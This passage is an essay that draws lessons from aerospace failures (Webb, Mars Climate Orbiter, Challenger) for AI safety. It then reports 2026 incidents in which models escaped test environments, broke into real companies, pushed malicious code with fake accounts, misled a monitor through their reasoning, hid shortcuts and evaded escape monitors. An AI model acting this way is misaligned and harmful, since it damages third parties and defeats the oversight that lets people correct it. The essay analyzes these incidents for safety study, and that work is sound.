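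The supplier estimated the reliability of these devices without field or test data. Kalia and colleagues estimated that each type would work between 99.94 and 99.96 percent of the time. Webb needed all 178 devices to release, so if failures are independent, it had about a 7 to 10 percent chance of at least one failing.

Human error was another danger, and this calculation only partly covers it. By 2018, workers had damaged the telescope's propulsion valves with the wrong cleaning solvent, dozens of screws had come loose from the sunshield in a vibration test, and faulty wiring had sent too much voltage into some instruments. An independent review found that such mistakes had cost $600 million and delayed the project by 18 months.

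In February 2019, the project adopted stricter checks based on what NASA had learned from losing the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. For the most delicate work, a NASA specialist had to inspect the part or watch the step and sign for it before anyone closed up the area. The team also looked for causes that could make several parts fail together. When a release device failed in testing late that year, the supplier redesigned it and tested the new version. At the launch site, specialists checked about 600 more points.

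### When more testing adds risk

Leitner and Hyde, two NASA engineers from outside the Webb project, spent about three months reviewing its risks, starting in December 2020. They explain in *Aerospace America* that nobody could test the whole spacecraft as it would fly, because no vacuum chamber was large enough to unfold it in. Engineers had to test the telescope and the sunshield separately, and had to run both tests in Earth's gravity.

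Gravity could make test results worse on the ground than they would be in space, because large, flimsy structures sag. It could also make them better. For example, gravity might pull a cable tight on the ground that would be slack in space, and the sunshield might need that tension to open fully. The designers couldn't remove this uncertainty, so they left margins for stray light, imperfect images and temperatures slightly higher than planned.

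Many people wanted to keep unfolding the sunshield until it worked several times in a row without a surprise. But every test so far had produced a surprise that led to a repair or adjustment, and repeated folding was wearing out the material. Leitner and Hyde looked at the recent problems together and concluded that many came from gravity, wear, or the pressure on the people doing the work. Another test would almost certainly have increased the risk, so NASA shipped the telescope without one.

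No similar telescopes existed, so they had to judge the remaining danger without a track record. They put the chance that a failed deployment would ruin the mission in NASA's lowest category, from 0.1 to 2 percent. The engineers' estimates for the 178 release devices alone imply a 7 to 10 percent chance, with each device failing about once in 1,700 to 2,500 uses. To keep the total risk from these devices at 2 percent, each could fail only about once in 8,800 uses. The estimates used deliberately conservative assumptions, which may explain the difference.

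Webb launched on December 25, 2021, and had finished unfolding by January 12. Every device worked. This one success does little to settle which estimate was better, since success was likely under both. Kalia and his colleagues warn that such calculations don't fully account for shared causes, tight clearances or workmanship.

### The wrong units on the way to Mars

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, because software on the ground used the wrong units. The spacecraft had wheels that controlled which way it pointed, and it regularly fired small thrusters to slow them down. These firings also pushed it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's software reported the push in pound-seconds, but the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) expected newton-seconds, as the specification required. They therefore underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45.

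The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators had expected. The orbiter had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight tended to turn it. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel this out, then dropped the idea without telling the navigators.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces how estimates of the orbiter's first closest approach to Mars changed. The lowest altitude the orbiter was thought able to survive was 80 kilometres.

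| When | Altitude above Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last planned course correction, September 15 | 226 km |
| Estimates over the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | as low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss | 57 km |

This mistake could still have been corrected after launch. The navigators noticed something odd in April, within a week of starting to use the software's files. One method of calculating the route kept placing the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. Most of the thrusters' push was at right angles to the line from Earth, which made it hard to measure directly, but the spacecraft was calculating its own velocity changes in the correct units and sending them to Earth. The navigators didn't know about this data until long after launch.

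They discussed the discrepancy by email and never filed the formal report that would have obliged someone to resolve it. Shortly before arrival, people discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path, but nobody had analysed or rehearsed it, and by then there was no time. On September 27, four days after the loss, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the problem, and they had the answer two days later.

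NASA officials soon blamed the checks that missed the original error more than the error itself, according to SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. The investigation board agreed and found eight contributing causes, including poor communication, inadequate training and failing to test the ground software from end to end. One navigation group was running three Mars missions at once, and only the orbiter's own navigator and the team's leader were assigned to the orbiter.

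The board's second report, NASA (2000), examined the causes of these failures. Under NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy, the Mars programme had accepted large cuts in money and staff. To save money, the project's managers kept most of JPL's technical experts out of the design work. One team built the spacecraft and another flew it, with no systems engineer connecting them. When the board asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated. The managers had paid much more attention to cost and schedule than to risk.

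The policy had also produced successes. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, a separate review of the same period, praised Deep Space 1, a mission launched in 1998 that proved several new technologies in space. Such successes can make cuts look safe when the cuts have reduced the margin for error but not yet caused a failure.

The board worked quickly because a sister craft, Mars Polar Lander, was due to land on December 3. It recommended checking the units, adding navigators and encouraging everyone to raise concerns. It also found that losing the orbiter had made some of the lander's team defensive, so they were communicating badly. NASA lost the lander too. Investigators thought its software had most probably mistaken the jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines too early, an error that fixing the orbiter's mistakes could not have prevented.

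### What launch organizations learn from failure

Rocket launches are good for studying how organizations learn because they often fail and the failures are usually obvious. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) asked whether organizations improve with experience because of their successes or their failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches by organizations in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, about one in eleven. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organization's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

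Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They seemed to learn little from success, though Madsen and Desai acknowledged that organizations in other industries might learn more from it. Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, organizations would lose half of what they learned from a success in about eight months, and half of what they learned from a failure in about six years.

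Failures weren't assigned at random, so some other difference between the organizations may explain part of the result. A failed launch might, for example, bring in more money or prompt a switch to a better rocket. The finding also comes from organizations that could lose a rocket and build another. It therefore supports ordinary trial and error, and is discouraging for anyone who has to rely on a record of successes.

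Foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. Foam broke off again when Columbia launched in January 2003, and this time the damage led to the deaths of all seven astronauts. The investigation recommended 29 changes. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports that Desai thought the responses differed so much because people counted one flight as a success and the other as a failure. He advised organizations to study small failures and near misses, which he and Madsen found they do badly.

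### Near misses and Challenger

Dillon and Tinsley tested this tendency in experiments with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, even though the near miss turned out well partly because of luck. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

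In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was a reasonable response to the evidence. If a hazard has a known one in ten chance of destroying a spacecraft, surviving it once doesn't improve the odds next time. If the odds are unknown, survival is some evidence that they are good, but usually not much. Someone who thinks a one in ten risk and a one in a hundred risk are equally likely should still give the one in ten risk a 48 percent chance after one survival.

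But the participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior* (Sundali, Safford and Croson, 2012) describes a similar result from later work by Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague: people were less likely to buy flood insurance for a house that had escaped damage in a hurricane. If the error is in how people feel about the odds, giving them more accurate odds may not correct it.

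How people describe a near miss can help an organization learn from it. An article on PreventionWeb distinguishes near misses that seem to show a system is resilient from those that seem to show it is vulnerable, and the first kind can encourage people to take more risks. A study that Madsen co-wrote, reported by ScienceBlog, found that people at NASA recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders emphasized the project's importance.

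Diane Vaughan calls it the normalization of deviance when a whole organization reacts to warnings this way for years and its people gradually come to accept as normal something their own standards once treated as a warning. She developed the idea from the loss of Challenger in January 1986.

The shuttle's boosters came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analyzed it, decided the ring still had enough margin, and kept flying. Damage appeared again on later flights, and was sometimes worse, but each safe return made it easier to accept. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold weather would stiffen the rings, but they couldn't prove it to their managers. The launch went ahead, a joint failed,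 and seven people died.

Vaughan's explanation is more troubling than recklessness, because the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures. Dillon and Tinsley's participants felt safer after one lucky result. At NASA, engineers and managers recorded their acceptance of the damage in official reviews, so the next group had good reason to think someone had already dealt with the problem. Formal reviews are only useful if reviewers can still conclude that an earlier review was wrong.

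### Byrnes and Achiam on requirements

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI safety can succeed by adopting the normal practices of other engineering fields. In 2021 he said people worried about extinction were rejecting these practices, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such a smart group had ever made. In 2022 he proposed that developers write a specification, hundreds of pages long, of what an AI should do in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

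Byrnes wrote his post partly as a reply. He accepts that the method works but thinks its first step is impossible for the AI that companies most want to build. Webb's engineers could say exactly what each pin had to do, but a company might want an AI to found and run a business as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for running a cloud computing business in 1994, because that kind of business didn't exist yet. The AI would be valuable because it could find things to do that its developers hadn't imagined.

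Byrnes still thinks developers need the method. An AI that gets its first real chance to take power permanently is in the same position as Parker's sensor entering the corona, and he considers the practices his colleagues used the "bare minimum" for making something work the first time in a very new situation. He suggests that the requirements for an AI might describe its motives instead of its actions, but researchers still lack the theory needed to check them.

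Some evidence also supports Achiam. A commenter on the post who broadly agrees with Byrnes pointed out that much of the safety work on current systems consists of writing a huge specification, covering everything from medical advice to requests for help with bioweapons. Developers keep expanding it as the models improve. Another commenter thought such specifications worked fairly well for today's models. This is a reason to keep writing them, but it doesn't show whether they would still work for an AI with the options Byrnes describes.

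Byrnes thinks that specifying only what an AI must not do helps less than it appears to. A capable AI trying to get something done would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it followed literally. If it reliably followed the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" would be enough. Either way, developers would still have to work out how to make the AI obey.

Another commenter offered a more practical version, based on the work of Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticized the high-reliability theorists. In her method, engineers list the outcomes they can't accept, then the states in which something outside their control could cause those outcomes. If lightning would destroy a device, being outdoors in a thunderstorm is such a state, and engineers design the system to avoid it.

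This approach answers Byrnes better than a list of rules for the AI, because some of the dangerous states involve the people and computers around it. A developer could decide, for example, that no AI may change its own training code without human review, and could check that this rule is followed without understanding the AI's motives. The approach gets weaker as the AI becomes able to reach dangerous states that nobody listed, or to persuade the reviewer. It seems well suited to limiting what AI can do before the critical attempt, but much less suited to an AI that people can no longer restrain.

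A third suggestion was to make narrow parts of an AI system extremely reliable, say 99.99 percent successful at one task. Byrnes replied that reliability under familiar conditions may not hold after a distribution shift. Developers had made language models very dependable at some tasks, but after years of work nobody had built one that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules.

Even the familiar kind of reliability gets expensive beyond about 99.9 percent, where each further improvement costs far more than the last, according to a commenter who had worked on large cloud computing systems. Engineers also have to give up features they can't prove correct, make changes more slowly, and investigate oddities that have done no harm. Byrnes doubts that AI companies have the ability, the culture, the time or in most cases even the desire to work this way. NASA could launch the Webb telescope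 years late because nobody else was about to launch a rival.

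## Frontier AI developers: learning from the failures they can observe

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do have rivals and compete to release new models every few months. In 2026 several of them had failures serious enough to learn from. No AI tried to take over in any of these cases, and people could study the failures afterwards. They are roughly the early warnings Barak expected, so they give some evidence of how companies respond to warnings.

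### Break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records for anything similar. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

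The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic's instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

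Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

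One wrong setting was enough to cause all this because there were few other safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company usually reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests were over.

Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had seen nothing unusual. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found only in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

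Levitt and March pointed out that competitors have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. But in this case a competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which might otherwise not have begun for months.

### A first diagnosis that didn't last

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were simulated, so they seemed to have made an understandable mistake.

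By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its investigators edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in it. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real.

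Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, persisting with a task even when this could do harm. The company also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

A separate incident supports the second diagnosis because it can't be blamed on a mistaken setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

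In its July account, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting, though it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When investigators reran that model's incident, it kept attacking most of the time, so it may have stopped by chance in the original incident.

Unlike the other organizations in these cases, an AI developer with a full record of an incident can restart the model partway through as often as it likes, changing one detail each time. The Air Force could not rerun the B-52 crash at Thule in this way. Repeated reruns solve much of the problem of learning from a single event, but only if the developer has the record and someone knows which of several hundred million records to open.

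### What the audits and monitors missed

Anthropic audits its models for alignment before release, but these audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Nobody had tested the models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in its published accounts of earlier models, but it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely.

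The company also traced part of the problem to a training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on some tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for giving up honestly. Anthropic had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazier, and little evidence that they helped. The version trained without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

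Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left those tasks out. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained Mythos 5 and finished its training with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

This decision was reasonable on the evidence available, which makes it worrying. The benefit to users was obvious, and the harm to alignment was too small to distinguish from noise. The Drell panel wanted a nuclear weapon's supporters to be required to show that it was safe. Under a similar rule, the small drop in test scores would have counted for more. Anthropic writes that it won't accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models.

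Investigators also checked whether existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, an AI model, reviews records after the fact for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When investigators showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A shared mistaken belief also caused four checks to fail at Minot, where every crew expected harmless missiles, but here the monitor got the belief from the model it was supposed to check.

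### Whether the fixes worked

Anthropic stopped its security tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Before resuming, it built a system that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment as they happen, and it moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments. It asked outside testers to verify isolation before every test, to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to tell models what they may attack. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

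To test the models, Anthropic built simulations of the incidents, in which an automated tester simulated the outside world and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise, and the share in which it tried to break out of its test environment while working on other tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
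|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models, did much better than Mythos 5. They also attempted to escape less often than older models, but they took harmful actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

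The models took severely harmful actions only after describing their surroundings as fake in some way, and in these tests they were right. The results may therefore overstate the danger of a model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, and understate the danger of one that behaves well because it recognizes a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

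The practical fixes should make the next accident of this kind less likely, and several would still be useful with much stronger AI. Sealing test environments should work even for an AI able to take over, at least until it can find its own way out, as OpenAI's models did in July. But people could find the four cases by searching the records because Claude didn't try to conceal what it had done. Anthropic expects that future models may subvert its monitors or behave better when they detect a test. Searching the records probably wouldn't expose an AI that was waiting for a chance it could win.

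### Flawed practice tasks

Developers learned some of the year's lessons before anyone outside a company was harmed. Models learn many of their skills by practising on tasks and receiving rewards for success. If a task is flawed, a model can collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic has found that such tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

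In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier point. By spring, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of them. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use.

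Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that it knew were open to cheating, something it was otherwise trying to avoid. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested ever did. The experiment is a good substitute for experience because it identified a cause before that cause had produced a disaster. But as with the reactor test at Idaho Falls, researchers had to choose the failure in advance.

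### Penalizing what a model admits

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If developers penalize a model during training for the reasoning it writes, the model may learn to write different reasoning while behaving the same way. Developers therefore try not to reward or penalize this reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone watching only the first number would have thought that the penalty was working.

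Punishing missile officers at Malmstrom for small errors had made their test scores uninformative in much the same way. Google found its mistake, measured the effect and published the result, which it cites as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Of the year's lessons, this one seems the most likely to hold for stronger AI, because it concerns what training rewards rather than how capable a particular model is. But knowing the lesson hasn't been enough to prevent the mistake. Anthropic works hard to avoid training on written reasoning, yet it found that several misconfigurations had caused some of its runs to do so. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists this among several lapses the company disclosed in August, along with a case of unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources.

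### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

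The failure here was in the model, and the company's own tests found it before customers had the model. This is better than anything in the history of the SRAM-A missile, which stayed on alert for 16 years after engineers first raised concerns. It is also some evidence against Christiano's fear that nothing would force companies to deal with alignment. OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market, and in November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

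GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI removed the tendencies it had found or made a model better at passing the tests. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't show how much the company uses it internally, which matters if the danger is an AI working on AI research.

### The case for catching mistakes as they come

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter, is the most carefully argued defence of learning as one goes. It proposes that developers accept that they won't understand alignment well enough in time, and concentrate on detecting and correcting misalignment.

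A developer would train a model and audit it with many methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning appeared, staff would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. Once a model passed, the developer would release it gradually and keep monitoring it. Anthropic followed much the same procedure when it discarded three days of training in February.

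The case depends on how hard it would be for a misaligned model to avoid detection. The model would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its written reasoning or in the internal signals that researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many fake ones while people routinely checked its work. No single safeguard would be reliable, but the essay conjectures that about six good ones could catch any dangerous model of roughly human ability. If each safeguard missed one misaligned model in ten and they failed independently, all six would miss only one in a million.

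The essay is candid about its weaknesses. Each time developers adjust their training until the warnings stop, they apply some pressure towards models that pass the checks for the wrong reason. How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Suppose each attempt has a probability *a* of producing an aligned model, which always passes, and that a misaligned model slips through with probability *e*. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned is then

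(1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*).

If half of all attempts succeed and the checks miss one misaligned model in a hundred, about 1 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, about half are. The developer doesn't know the success rate *a*, but it can count the attempts it takes to get a pass, which would be about two in the first case and about fifty in the second. So a model that passes after dozens of failures deserves much less trust than one that passes at once. If each correction also teaches the model something about the checks, the miss rate *e* rises, and a larger share of the models that pass are misaligned.

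Anthropic does not propose this approach for AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Such a system might get around the safeguards in ways no human tester could have thought of. The hope is that by then developers will have trustworthy AIs of about human level to help with the research. On this view, early alignment work will look more like today's machine learning than aerospace engineering. Byrnes would probably agree with that prediction, but it worries him.

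The essay noted that essentially no model so far had been misaligned in a way that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. Strictly speaking, this was still true after the summer of 2026, because Anthropic could write a test that exposed the problem in Mythos 5 once it knew what to look for. But the company's audits and monitoring had missed it. Developers have to detect such problems before they cause harm, with the checks that people have thought of by then.

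### METR's review

Anthropic periodically publishes an assessment of the risks from its models. In August 2026 it raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the same edition, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its filtering, which affected its rating for chemical and biological risks.

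Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. It also lists ways this experience could mislead: models might have hidden abilities, they might recognize tests more often than anyone thinks, and relevant tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think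 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal document. Still, its finding is a serious problem for the bumpers strategy, which needs the checks themselves to provide the safety. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their good record is little evidence that stronger models will be safe.

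In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February assessment didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November METR agreed that this risk had been low in July, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. Such a threshold is meant to mark when to act, but two groups with access to much of the same evidence couldn't be sure whether a model had passed it.

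By then METR had better access. In October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains this as a way to be accountable for information it can't publish. The arrangement is an improvement on the secrecy around nuclear weapons, where outsiders waited decades for information. The public still has to take much of what METR finds on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

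### Models that are harder to watch

In May 2026, drawing partly on 25 interviews with experts, AISI researchers predicted in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) that overseeing AI would get harder. On December 2, AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The findings came from AISI's testing of models before release since May.

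According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do this over very long stretches.

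In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name.

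These results come from a version without its safeguards, which the researchers had asked to behave this way. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs, so if it refused about equally often in every environment, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one in six of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI has no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful.

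The mathematics result may matter most for the bumpers strategy. The 2025 essay assumed that a dangerous model couldn't do much more thinking without writing it down than models of that time could. That limit would have made it hard for a model to plan against several safeguards at once without leaving a trace. Within about a year and a half, the assumption was much weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that alignment "is not solved", which makes oversight more important just as it is getting harder.

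The break-ins complicate this. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor that could read it, while AISI's monitor missed escapes partly because it couldn't read any reasoning. Developers probably need both monitors that read a model's reasoning and monitors that don't, and need to make sure the two kinds don't fail for the same reason.

### Written policies and observed conduct

Well before these incidents, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that every AI system is deployed by a human organization, and that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organization.

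By 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these policies against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

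Some of the lowest scores were for independent challenge within the company. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored close to zero on plans to look for risks nobody had yet identified. That gap is significant because nobody had thought to run the tests that would have exposed Mythos 5.

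These scores measure what companies promise. Engineers at a company with a vague policy may still be careful, and staff may ignore even a detailed policy. A reader could not have predicted from the scores that Anthropic would freeze its training tasks for a month, or move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as it did in the spring. The company with the best written policy also ran security tests for months behind a single barrier and released the version of Mythos 5 that its employees liked better.

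Outsiders see mostly what companies choose to publish, which biases any account of their conduct. Anthropic appears often in this one partly because it discloses more than most. A developer that has published nothing may have had fewer incidents or may not have looked for them. The pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is one of the few attempts to examine several companies in the same way. It covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

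In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company could succeed if the main requirements are operational excellence and people who care. If the technical problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping criticism in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act on them. They see the same conditions across the technology industry, including constant rush, a dislike of bad news, and safety procedures that nobody has shown to work. They recommend senior safety staff, honest investigation of near misses, and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault.

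The summer's incidents fit this account well. Anthropic had already described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models and had long known that models could learn bad behaviour from flawed tasks.

Kroll and his co-authors reject the worry about a future AI takeover as a distraction from such problems. Rejecting it seems hasty, since some hazards are unforeseen, as the accident at Thule was. But a company worried about takeover has just as much reason to want the practices they recommend.

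### What reporting laws add

Until recently, companies could choose whether to disclose incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

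These laws make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill, and they could help developers learn from each other as airlines do. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had chosen to publish. A legal duty to disclose would give developers such information more reliably, provided that regulators pass on what they learn.

The laws also make companies' written policies legally enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

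A duty to report "critical" incidents may still not cover near misses such as Google's training run, which went wrong but hurt nobody, even though other developers could learn a lot from it. A reporting deadline also helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. Anthropic had records of its January break-in for about seven months before anyone there knew that there was something to report.

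## What safety culture can contribute if alignment is hard

Reporting laws, monitors and outside reviews help a company learn from failures that people can find and survive. If alignment is fairly easy, this may be enough. If it is hard, a company could do all of this well and still reach the critical attempt without knowing how to align the AI it has built. Safety culture would then matter mainly because it affects whether the company stops before that attempt.

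### How hard alignment might be

AI researchers often use a scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic to describe their disagreement about how hard alignment is. It runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" to "impossible". P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists have worked on it since 1971, and it may need an idea nobody has had yet.

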